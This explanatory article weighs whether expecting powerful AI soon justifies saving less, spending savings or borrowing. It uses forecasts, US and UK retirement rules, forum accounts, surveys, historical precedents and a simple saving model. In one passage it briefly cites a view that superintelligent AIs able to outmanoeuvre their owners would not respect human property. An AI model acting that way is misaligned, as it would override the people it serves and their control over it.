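# Whether to borrow, stop saving or spend down savings because of short AI timelines

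## The question and the financial terms it depends on

Some people who expect very capable AI within a few years doubt that they will ever need retirement savings. They think that by the time they are old, AI will either have killed everyone or made everyone so rich that no one needs a pension. Whether they should therefore save less, spend their savings or borrow depends on forecasts about technology. People have debated this question since at least early 2024, mostly on internet forums, and in 2026 Elon Musk brought a version of it to a much larger audience.

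On 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Annapurna asked whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led any readers to stop saving, work less or get through their "bucket list" before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. The first two replies argued against it. One commenter, Ustice, wrote that even someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have a whole life ahead of them.

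### Stopping, spending down and borrowing

The post groups actions together even though some are much harder to reverse than others. It also leaves out borrowing, which is one way to pay for a bucket list.

Stopping saving is the easiest choice to undo, since a worker can start again with the next paycheck. But the worker can't recover the growth on the missed years. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 invested at 30 becomes about $55,000 by 65 in today's money. US law also limits how much a person can put into tax-favoured accounts each year. For a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, the employee limit rises from $24,500 in 2026 to $25,500 in 2027 (Percival, *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027*, 2026). Someone who skips three years at the 2027 limit loses $76,500 of contribution room. Workers aged 50 and over get an extra allowance, which is $8,500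 a year for most of them in 2027. At that rate, making up the lost room takes nine years.

Spending down means using up existing savings. A person who withdraws $100,000 from a 401(k) and regrets it normally has 60 days to put the money into another retirement account. After that, replacing the money takes almost four years of contributions at the annual maximum, and the person will usually also owe considerable tax on the withdrawal.

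Of the three choices, borrowing is the hardest to reverse once the money is spent. The borrower still owes the loan, with interest, out of future income, whether or not the forecast behind it comes true.

### When AI might arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution within a decade. AGI and transformative AI need not arrive together, and a saver's bills depend on what happens to the economy.

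An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is best stated as probabilities over dates, because someone who says "AGI by 2030" may mean a 50% chance or near certainty, and those call for different amounts of saving. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI kills everyone or causes a comparable catastrophe.

As of late 2026, published AI timelines differ by decades. At the short end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Its largest single piece of evidence is an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now progressing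 at about twice the historical rate.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, give a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, is at the long end of the range of forecasts. It uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though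 products of medians are only approximate. A 35-year-old who plans to retire at 65 will do so around 2056, and the panel's forecasts imply a roughly even chance of AGI by then.

The panel's dates seem too late. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR measured a model at just over three hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had underestimated it even more.

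The shortest forecasts may still be wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. Forecasters with the shortest timelines also revise their estimates quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the automated researcher, now expected in 2027, would arrive before 2029. Someone who spends their savings because of one revision can't get the money back if the next revision moves the date later.

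None of these is a forecast of when money will stop mattering. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence, with a range from 8 months to nearly 10 years, and people will presumably still have to pay rent during that time.

### What a saved dollar is worth in four futures

The usual reason to save is to smooth consumption, which means moving money between periods of life so that spending doesn't swing widely. A dollar does more good in a lean year than in a well-paid one. How much more depends partly on risk aversion, which is how much more a person minds a loss than they value an equal gain. Economists write it as γ. The higher a person's γ, the more weight they should give to futures in which they would be poor.

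If AI causes human extinction, savings will be worth nothing. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, but this is weak evidence because forecasters can't earn points for correctly predicting extinction. Many people who ask whether to stop saving think extinction is much more likely. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, has stopped paying into a 401(k) for this reason.

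If AI produces abundance and everyone gets a share, a saved dollar is worth little, because its owner already has most of what it would buy. Elon Musk makes a version of this argument. On a podcast in January 2026, he advised listeners not to bother "squirreling money away" for a retirement one or two decades off (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). He expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and he expects everyone to have an income that buys whatever they want. In June, around the stock-market listing that made him the first trillionaire, he said money itself would stop being relevant (Rogelberg, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, 2026).

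HousingWire printed a fuller version of the January remark, in which Musk says saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". That condition is too weak, because AI could outthink all of humanity and take over white-collar work, as Musk predicts, and a person without savings would still be worse off unless somebody also paid them an income. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, a personal-finance column from the United Arab Emirates, Varghese gives an example in which AI cuts a household's bills by 100 dirhams a month but fewer shifts cut its pay by 400, leaving it 300 short. Varghese also asks which country would pay a "universal high income" to somebody who works in one place and retires in another, which Musk's forecast doesn't settle.

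Saved money would do almost nothing for its owner after either extinction or abundance. A person can therefore add the two probabilities together and conclude that saving is pointless, without deciding whether the future will be terrible or wonderful. But the two outcomes differ on whether to hurry through a bucket list. StanislavKrym, the other commenter on the LessWrong thread, pointed out that hurrying makes sense only if superintelligence is going to take the opportunities away. Extinction would do that. In a world of abundance, a trip to Patagonia would still be possible, and cheaper, so a person who had saved instead of going would mostly have lost some time.

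A third possibility is an economy in which labour earns little and capital earns much. A dollar saved and invested is worth more in that economy than it is now, because wages no longer cover living expenses but returns on assets do. StanislavKrym had something like this in mind when warning of a "permanent underclass". Metaculus forecasters expect that five years after AGI only about 40% of the US population will have a job, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people had answered that question, and their range runs from 18% to 56%. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) is optimistic about AI and has bet on it by owning shares in an index fund, which is close to the opposite of Musk's advice. That bet could disappoint even if AI succeeds because, as Varghese notes, competing firms with the same tools may cut prices, in which case the gains go to customers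 and investments earn little extra.

The last possibility is an ordinary future, in which people still grow old, pay bills and need retirement money, and a saved dollar is worth the usual amount. This could happen even if AI keeps advancing. Varghese observes that cheap robots might lower the cost of building an apartment block, but the rent near a particular school would still depend on how many homes are there and how many people want them.

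Most disagreements over saving are about how to divide probability among these four scenarios. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes scaling retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI does not arrive before retirement. This in effect treats savings as worthless in any world that AI transforms. The obvious problem with that rule is the capital-heavy economy, where savings could be valuable.

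### How retirement accounts work

A milder response to short timelines is to keep saving but avoid retirement accounts, so the money stays easy to withdraw. Jeff Kaufman argued in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that this is often a mistake in the US, because the accounts are less restrictive and more protective than people think.

The main attraction of retirement accounts is their tax treatment. With a traditional 401(k), the saver defers income tax on contributions until withdrawal. With a Roth account, the saver pays income tax before contributing and owes nothing on the growth if the money stays in until retirement. Kaufman adds that in an ordinary investment account, the saver pays tax on nominal gains, including the part due to inflation. If $10,000 doubles while prices rise by 50%, a 15% tax on the gain takes $1,500, which is 30% of the $5,000 gain after inflation.

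Many employers add money when an employee contributes, which is called an employer match. If the employer adds 50 cents per dollar, contributing $1,000 of salary puts $1,500 in a traditional account. An employee in the 24% tax bracket who withdrew it all early, paying income tax and a further 10%, would still keep $990, compared with $760 from taking the $1,000 as pay. This assumes that the plan permits the withdrawal and that the employee has stayed long enough to own the match, since some employers require a minimum period of service. From the 2027 tax year, the federal government will also offer low and moderate earners a match of up to $1,000 a year, with the first payments in 2028.

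Workers without a good 401(k) can open an individual retirement account (IRA). The annual contribution limit stays at $7,500 for 2027 (Stimson, *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027*, 2026). Kaufman suggests a Roth IRA as a fallback, but high earners may not be allowed to contribute to one. For single people, eligibility in 2026 phases out between $153,000 and $168,000 of income (IRS, *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500*, 2025).

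These advantages come with a charge for early withdrawal. The IRS, the US tax authority, generally charges a 10% tax, on top of income tax, on money that a saver withdraws before age 59½. It allows many exceptions, some of which apply to only one kind of account.

| Reason for withdrawing before 59½ | 401(k) | IRA |
|---|---|---|
| A series of substantially equal payments | No charge | No charge |
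| Leaving the employer in or after the year one turns 55 | No charge | 10% |
| First home, up to $10,000 | 10% | No charge |
| Higher education costs | 10% | No charge |
| Unreimbursed medical costs above 7.5% of income | No charge | No charge |
| Emergency expenses, up to $1,000 a year | No charge | No charge |
| Total and permanent disability | No charge | No charge |

Kaufman's most useful point, which matches the official rules, is that a saver can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and then take the original contributions back without tax or penalty. The IRS's *Key Points to Know about Early Retirement Distributions* confirms that the 10% charge doesn't apply to contributions on which the saver has already paid tax. Kaufman goes too far when he writes that after five years a saver can take gains out "tax-free" through equal payments, because that exception removes only the 10% charge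 and the saver still owes income tax on the gains. As he acknowledges, some of these routes also require the employer's permission or a change of job.

He also says that, as of February 2024, about the first $1.5 million in retirement accounts was protected in bankruptcy, and that creditors who won a lawsuit could take money from an IRA but not from a 401(k). Means tests for public benefits and college aid also mostly ignored retirement savings. An ordinary account lacks these protections, which matter more if its owner has also borrowed.

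Kaufman's case for flexibility is weaker in the UK, where savers generally cannot touch a private pension before 55, rising to 57 in April 2028, except through ill health. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group puts the tax charge on earlier access at 40% or more. The US charge is 10%, but it comes on top of income tax, so the gap between the two countries is narrower than those rates suggest. Still, a British 35-year-old who expects transformative AI by 2035 has no cheap way to spend pension money before then.

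## What people who expected catastrophe did with their money

Nate Soares is probably the best-known person to have stopped saving because of AI. In the summer of 2025 he told The Atlantic that he puts nothing into his 401(k) because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (Wong, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). On a podcast in October 2026, he said he still has the account from his time at Google, which he left in 2014, but has added nothing to it for about ten years (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, 2026). The host asked whether he saw a more than 50% chance that humans would be gone within a decade, and he said that was how it looked to him.

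Soares has stopped saving, but he hasn't said that he spent what he already had. A person who skipped contributions of $10,000 a year over the same ten years would now have about $126,000 less, assuming a 5% return after inflation, though they would have had the $100,000 to use in the meantime. Soares's forecast hasn't failed, because the decade he is worried about is still ahead, but retirement money kept its value during the years he skipped contributions.

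Wong's article says Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, offered a "similar rationale". Hendrycks expects a world in which "everything is fully automated" by the time he could draw on retirement funds, and he added "if we're around". Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, a retelling on the news site Futurism, leaves out the automation and the "if", and says Hendrycks expects humanity to be gone by his retirement. The difference matters to a saver because full automation could also lead to the capital-heavy economy, in which savings would be valuable. The remarks Wong quotes also don't cover what Hendrycks does with his own pay. Of the two "experts" in Futurism's headline, only Soares is quoted as saying that he has stopped saving.

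### What people wrote on forums

In summer 2022 an AI alignment researcher told an acquaintance at a London party that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The acquaintance published the story in early 2024 and warned readers that it came from an imperfect memory. The story doesn't establish that the researcher's colleagues had stopped saving. British employers have to enrol most staff in a pension automatically, and the usual legal minimum was 8% of a band of earnings, including the employer's share, so anyone who stayed at that minimum was still saving something. The researcher may instead have meant that his colleagues had opted out altogether and were saving nothing.

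Several readers of the story replied that they still paid into their pensions. One suggested that people working to prevent a catastrophe could think of a pension as a performance bonus. But an Australian reader regretted every dollar they had put into superannuation, Australia's pension system, after Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora appeared in the same week. They explained that the latest dates they thought plausible for AGI had moved closer by more than their median had. That is a better reason to stop saving than an earlier median would be, because a pension pays out in the cases where AGI arrives late.

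Two longer threads asked people how their AI timelines had changed their lives. In one, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, one commenter had opted out of workplace pension schemes. Another's timeline had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, which they compared to a terminal diagnosis. They went into counselling and took antidepressants, and they kept saving for retirement but spent more freely on quality of life and on parties with people they loved. A third had aimed to save 70% of their income and was now content with 30–50%. Even 30% is several times what a typical American household saves, so this commenter could save much less than before and still be in little danger of poverty.

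The LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* shows a similar range of responses. A self-described early-retirement "fanatic", who had accepted a much worse life in their twenties to save money, now spends more. AI was only part of the reason, because they had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that they disliked not working. Someone who expected everyone to be dead soon saw no point in retirement planning. Another commenter still planned to save up and retire early, mainly because giving up the plan would make them anxious, but they were also allowing themselves a little more fun and planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand.

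The most informative reply came from a young doctor in India who was saving despite thinking it more likely than not that they would be dead by their forties. The doctor expected AGI to either fix everything or kill everyone, and thought money would make no difference in either case. They were saving for a less likely case, in which AI arrived slowly and put people out of work for years before anyone paid them an income. Savings would matter then, especially in a country that couldn't afford to pay people an income. Soares also puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%, but he stopped saving. The difference seems to lie in how much each would need money if they survived.

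One of the more optimistic commenters, who gave 94% odds of an acceptable outcome, reached a weaker form of the doctor's conclusion. They held a broad index fund to cover a scenario they thought unlikely, in which AI goes well, there is little or no basic income, shares still pay a return and money still buys something useful.

These threads show that some people have changed how they save, and they are good evidence of the reasons. They don't show how common this is, because people whose lives have changed have much more to write in answer to a question like "how have timelines affected you?" than people who are still paying into their pensions as before. Among these commenters, cutting back on saving is much more common than stopping altogether, and none of those described here had borrowed.

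### A couple who spent savings on donations

The best-documented case of spending down is that of Jeff Kaufman, who defended retirement accounts in 2024, and his wife, Julia Wise. They had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they gave 81%, about $11,900 a month, according to Kaufman's *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026). To do this, they withdrew about $6,400 a month from their ordinary savings. They wanted to spend the money while it might still affect how the arrival of powerful AI goes, rather than to enjoy it before then.

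During the same year they were still paying $4,300 a month into retirement accounts, the maximum allowed. Over twelve months they took roughly $77,000 out of their non-retirement savings and put $52,000 into the retirement accounts, so they withdrew only about $25,000 on balance. Share prices then rose enough that their net worth grew by 18% after inflation. Kaufman now thinks they should stop contributing to the retirement accounts too, and he expects them to have given away the rest of their non-retirement savings by 2028.

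He considers three futures. Savings matter little in two of them, where AI goes very badly or very well. They would give them a better life only if AI turns out to be "not that big a deal", which he thinks is becoming unlikely. Later in the post, he gives rough odds for 2028 and warns against putting much weight on them: 10% that things have gone very badly, 10% that they have gone really well, and 35% for "weird futures" in which people are alive and it isn't clearly good. His three futures don't include these weird ones, where it is hardest to say what savings would be worth. In a footnote, he does address a bad future in which people survive. He calls it the largest risk and says he has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much.

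The same footnote shows that the couple are risking little. If they paid off their house, they would have about $1 million left. Withdrawing 4% of that annually, together with rent from the parts of the house they let, would give them close to $100,000 a year before tax. A reader with far smaller savings wrote that the post made them slightly anxious and wondered whether they should build a more solid retirement plan instead of giving more. Kaufman and Wise's example shows that people with large savings will act on short timelines, but it is much less useful for deciding what someone without such savings should do.

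### What surveys have measured

In response to Elon Musk's claim that AI will make retirement saving irrelevant, Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that about 6% of the roughly 200 respondents, or about 12 people, weren't worried about retirement and would let AI handle the future. The other 94% would stick with their savings plans. Respondents chose to take part, and what they said they would do may differ from what they have done. The poll was about the abundance Musk predicts, so neither answer would have been a good fit for someone who had stopped saving because they expected extinction.

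TIAA, an American retirement-services company, announced a survey on AI, weight-loss drugs and retirement in *Longer Lives, Uncertain Costs* (2026). Cameron's *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* reports that 40 per cent of respondents considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. A third were very or extremely concerned that AI could disrupt their career or cut their earnings before they could retire comfortably. Respondents were worried about their pay, so the survey isn't evidence that many people doubt they will need a pension.

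The figure for Gen Z, the youngest workers, was 51% (Fore's *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation* (2026)). Yet 59% of Gen Z also feared that they would draw too much from their savings and run out of money before they died, which means they expected to grow old. In July, the financial firm Thrivent similarly found that 63% of Gen Z and 49% of baby boomers expected AI to hurt their retirement by reducing the number of jobs (InvestmentNews' *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (2026)).

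Many Americans cut back on saving in 2026, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Another TIAA survey found that 43% had reduced their retirement contributions in the past year, and Randall (2026), in *Inflation is gutting retirement savings and most Americans don't see what's coming*, put this in the context of rising prices. To learn how beliefs about AI affect saving, a researcher has to separate people who save less because of those beliefs from people who save less because groceries cost more.

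Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, came closest to doing that in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*. They used questions added to a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and again in December 2025, and looked only at people with jobs. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. The share who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% (Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026)).

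Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less, after the researchers adjusted for income, education, recent saving and many other characteristics. Economists would usually expect such workers to save more, as a precaution. But this fear can explain very little of the overall 10-point rise in the share of people expecting to save less. If another 5% of the workforce became worried, an 8-point effect would raise that share by about 0.4 points.

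Prices seem to have mattered far more than worries about AI. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. When the researchers adjusted for this, the association between AI worries and expecting to save less became somewhat smaller and less precise. The researchers suggest that worried workers may already have been short of money, or have expected to be. Few workers were worried, at most about 130 in the 2025 wave. The researchers also defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so someone who planned to move money from a bank account into shares might count as saving less.

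The study has two larger gaps as evidence on whether fear of catastrophe reduces saving. It recorded what people expected to do over the next year, but not what they did. And its questions were about losing a job, which is a reason to want savings. Testing the behaviour of people like Soares would require asking respondents how likely they think they are to be alive, or to need money, in 2050.

### Earlier fears of the end

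Economists asked a similar question about nuclear war. The best-known anecdote from the period is that analysts at RAND, a think tank close to the Pentagon, were so pessimistic that they didn't bother with their pensions. The story goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. A profile on the history site Bunk says Ellsberg wrote that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because he was so sceptical that he and his colleagues would save the world. The profile supports the story for Ellsberg but doesn't say that his colleagues made the same choice.

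Ellsberg lived to 92, so he went without the money through a long old age. This doesn't show that he was unreasonable in 1960, because even if the chance of a nuclear war was one in three, he was still most likely to grow old. The record is also biased, because people who stopped saving and were wrong lived to tell others about it, whereas a catastrophe would have left hardly anyone to say that they had been right. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence against today's pessimists than it first appears. It does show that people who stop saving and turn out to be wrong face several decades of ordinary bills.

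In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod compared the US private saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the clock stood nearer to midnight. It is hard to tell whether fear of war was the reason, because the clock's hands moved only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, and tax rates, inflation and the age of the population were changing over the same period.

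Slemrod's second study, published in 1990, compared industrial countries. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower. That looks too large to be the effect of fear alone. If households save 10% of their income and a tenth of them stop saving because they become convinced that war is coming, the national rate falls by only 1 point. For it to fall by 4 points, those households would have to spend 30% more than their income every year. Fear may well have affected the saving of people who didn't call war likely, but it is at least as plausible that the more fearful countries differed in other ways that affect saving.

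Bruce Russett, a political scientist, and Slemrod then studied individuals. Their 1993 paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used survey answers from the end of the Cold War and found that people whose fear of nuclear war had eased also tended to report saving more. This is better evidence than the national comparisons because it links each person's beliefs to their own saving. But it is still a correlation, and people who became generally more cheerful around 1990 might have reported both less fear and more saving without either causing the other.

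Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha, Ernesto Dal Bó and Justin Rao offered about two dozen of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. Nearly all of them preferred the $5, even to $500. The economists made the same offer to a group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the Second Coming but had set no date for it, and the Adventists were willing to wait for far smaller sums. Camping's followers therefore probably didn't choose the $5 just because they doubted that the economists would pay.

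The sample was tiny and the group unusual, and some followers may have taken the $5 partly to show their faith. But the result is hard to explain unless most of them meant what they said. It also indicates how certain they were, because someone who just wants the most money should take $5 over $500 only if the chance of being around to use the $500 is below 1%. A person who gave Camping's prophecy even odds should have waited for anything above $10. Soares's "more than 50%" is much closer to even odds than to 99%, and it is spread over ten years instead of four weeks.

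## Whether to save less or spend savings down

Under Denkenberger's rule, people multiply the amount they would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and would normally save $10,000 a year saves $2,000.

Denkenberger started on a more complicated model but settled for this rule because people are more likely to use something simple. His first calculations suggested that a person who wants to be as sure as before of not running out of money should save somewhat more than the rule implies. People who strongly dislike the risk of poverty would need to save a lot more than it implies.

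### How much to save if the money may never matter

Suppose a person lives for two periods and earns only in the first, with no interest and no pension. They save a share s of their earnings and spend the rest. There is a probability p that they will want the money in the second period. Otherwise AI has killed them or made them rich, and the savings do nothing for them. Economists often write the benefit of spending an amount c as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or as the logarithm of c when γ is 1, where γ is risk aversion. The best plan makes the last dollar equally useful in both periods, counting the second period at only p of its value:

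(1 − s)^(−γ) = p × s^(−γ)

Solving for s gives the share to save:

s = p^(1/γ) / (1 + p^(1/γ))

When p is 1, the share saved is 50% for any γ, which is the normal amount. When p is 0.2, the share falls to 16.7% if γ is 1 and to 36.9% if γ is 3. Those shares are 33% and 74% of the normal amount, compared with 20% under Denkenberger's rule.

| Chance of wanting the money | Denkenberger's rule, if X is the same | Model, γ = 1 | Model, γ = 2 | Model, γ = 3 |
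|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of normal | 67% | 83% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 62% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 18% | 35% |

Optimal saving in the model is higher than under the rule because the rule would leave some people very poor in old age. Someone who earns $100 and would normally spend $50 in each period would, under the rule, spend $90 in the first and keep $10 for the second. If they turn out to need the money, they would live on a ninth of what they spent before. At γ = 1, an extra dollar would then be worth nine times as much to them as it was in the first period, so saving it is worthwhile even with a one-in-five chance of needing it. At γ = 3, it would be worth 729 times as much.

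A state pension changes the answer a great deal. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the average US Social Security payment as $2,095 a month. That is a fifth of a salary of about $126,000 a year. If the model includes a pension worth a fifth of earnings, the normal saving share drops from 50% to 40%. At p = 0.2, a person with γ = 1 should then save nothing, while a person with γ = 3 should still save 24%. So someone who expects a state pension and isn't very averse to risk can defend stopping altogether, provided the pension survives until they retire and they keep working to earn it.

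Interest matters less. If savings earn 5% a year for 35 years, the person with γ = 1 saves the same share as before, and the person with γ = 3 saves 65% of their normal amount instead of 74%.

The model also allows only one decision, but a real saver can revise the plan. Someone who plans to save $10,000 a year from 30 to 65 but pauses for the first five years ends up with about 26% less at a 5% return. Catching up would require saving about $13,600 a year for the remaining 30 years. That is unpleasant but manageable, and having so long to catch up makes a pause at 30 much safer than one at 55.

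p is higher than Denkenberger's X, because people may still want their savings after transformative AI arrives. If X is 20% and there is a 25% chance of needing savings in a world that AI has transformed, p is 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 40%. In the model, the best amount to save is then 57% of the normal amount at γ = 1 and 85% at γ = 3. Schrager concludes that people need to save even if the best possible future materialises, which seems too strong, since a future in which everyone has a secure and generous income would surely be one of the best.

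### Taking the trip now

In 2026 a researcher who has studied the path to superhuman AI since 2010 advised LessWrong readers to take the family trip to Italy now. The researcher argued that if AGI goes well, people will be so much richer by 2040 that the money saved by skipping the trip will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The researcher concluded that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050, but warned against maxing out credit cards.

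The objection to hurrying through a bucket list, which Denkenberger also makes, applies here: if AI goes well, the trip will still be possible later, and cheaper. The advice is better for things that will not be available later. The same list includes a recommendation to spend more time with elderly relatives, because most people now in their eighties and nineties won't live long enough to benefit from better medicine. A trip to Italy with an 85-year-old grandmother is worth taking soon in all four futures, and would be even without AI.

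One reader replied that they would rather wait to spend their money if $1,000 invested now could become $1,000,000 by 2040, when there will be better things to buy. That would take a return of 64% a year for 14 years. Even at 30% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $39,000.

Enormous growth is also a weaker reason to save than it seems. In the two-period model, someone with γ = 3 who knew their savings would grow a thousandfold would save only about 1% of their earnings, because that would be plenty. Such growth should appeal mainly to people who would always have a use for more money. This reader may be one of them, having mentioned buying fractions of galaxies. The researcher answered that small investors would end up with galaxies only if power became concentrated enough to shut out billions of people, but not so concentrated that the richest owners could take the small investors' shares.

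Giving money away now is easier to justify, because a donation meant to make AI safer has to come before the AI is built. Denkenberger would rather people donated the money his rule frees up than spent it on a bucket list, and Kaufman and Wise have drawn on their savings for this purpose. Returns also diminish more slowly for donations than for personal spending. A second holiday in a year is usually less enjoyable than the first, but a second $5,000 probably helps a research group about as much as the first.

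Short timelines alone don't determine when to give. A donor who keeps some money back can use it in a crisis, when it may be clearer which projects matter. Giving everything now makes sense only if today's opportunities are better than those of the next few years. The donor also still needs something to live on if AI arrives later than expected.

### Mowshowitz's case for preparing for an ordinary life

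Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he advised readers to keep saving "most (but not all)" of what they otherwise would for retirement.

He first considered the chance that life stays fairly normal. AI developers might run out of training data while their systems were still not much stronger than those of 2023, or regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy. After more than three years of rapid progress, the first possibility looks remote, though regulation could still slow things down. But his advice can hold even if an ordinary future is unlikely. In the two-period model, a person with γ = 3 should save more than half the normal amount as long as the chance of wanting the money is above about 4%. For a person with γ =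 1, the threshold is 33%, and many people who worry about AI would put their chance of wanting the money below that.

He also argued that living as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for a week or a month, but after a while it feels empty and the future fills you with dread. He gave this as his own expectation and allowed that people differ. It is believable about a years-long binge, but the people who said on forums that they were saving less described spending a bit more on trips and parties, or worrying less about money. Mowshowitz also recommends getting the main bucket-list items in early, so his view is closer to the advice about Italy than it first appears.

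He gave only one line to a better argument, which is that people who have made no provision for a normal future will find it hard to admit a mistake. Someone who has spent all their savings has a strong motive to keep believing in short timelines, so keeping some makes it easier to change one's mind.

Mowshowitz's last reason was that assets give their owner influence, whether or not retirement ever comes. He wrote that cash would be highly valuable in some extreme situations, and a US saver could empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% charge plus income tax. He didn't describe the situations, which a LessWrong reader complained about, but moving somewhere safer or leaving a job to work on the problem are plausible examples. The saver would have to recognise the emergency in time, and money would have to keep some value during it.

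Mowshowitz's later writing casts doubt on the long-run value of assets. His *Dos Capital* (2026) calls it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. AIs that could outmanoeuvre their owners would have little reason to respect human ownership of shares. If humans did stay in control, he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. On this view, savings would be useful mainly before superintelligence, or if AI stalls. This fits his 2023 advice, but it leaves less reason to build up a fortune for use after superintelligence.

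### Reasons to save more

Several writers think that short timelines call for more saving, because AI could destroy wages long before it makes everyone rich. The research group Epoch AI has explained that human wages could crash if AI adds workers much faster than the economy can add railways, factories and other physical capital, because each extra worker would then produce less. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up significant savings as a buffer against such a crash.

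*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how large an effect such a fear could have. In the model, when transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Households split the income from that work, and a parameter, λ, sets how much each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, and at λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more.

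With λ = 1, households begin by saving about 80% of the economy's output. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, depending on whose AI timeline Maresca uses, compared with about 3% with λ = 0. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so nobody gets ahead and everyone has less to spend in the meantime.

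With λ = 0, the same households instead run down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. The case for saving more therefore depends almost entirely on whether wealth at arrival determines who benefits. Maresca assumes that it does, through markets or politics, but doesn't model how.

Maresca admits that the 80% figure is extreme. The model also leaves out the possibility of extinction, which would weaken the reason to save, and it fixes the total amount of AI labour. One reader objected that in reality savings would pay for data centres and so bring the benefits of AI sooner, making the saving less wasteful, and Maresca accepted this as a reasonable criticism. For an individual saver, the most important difference between the model and reality is that most people aren't racing to save. A household that starts early while its neighbours save as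 usual would get ahead if wealth turned out to matter.

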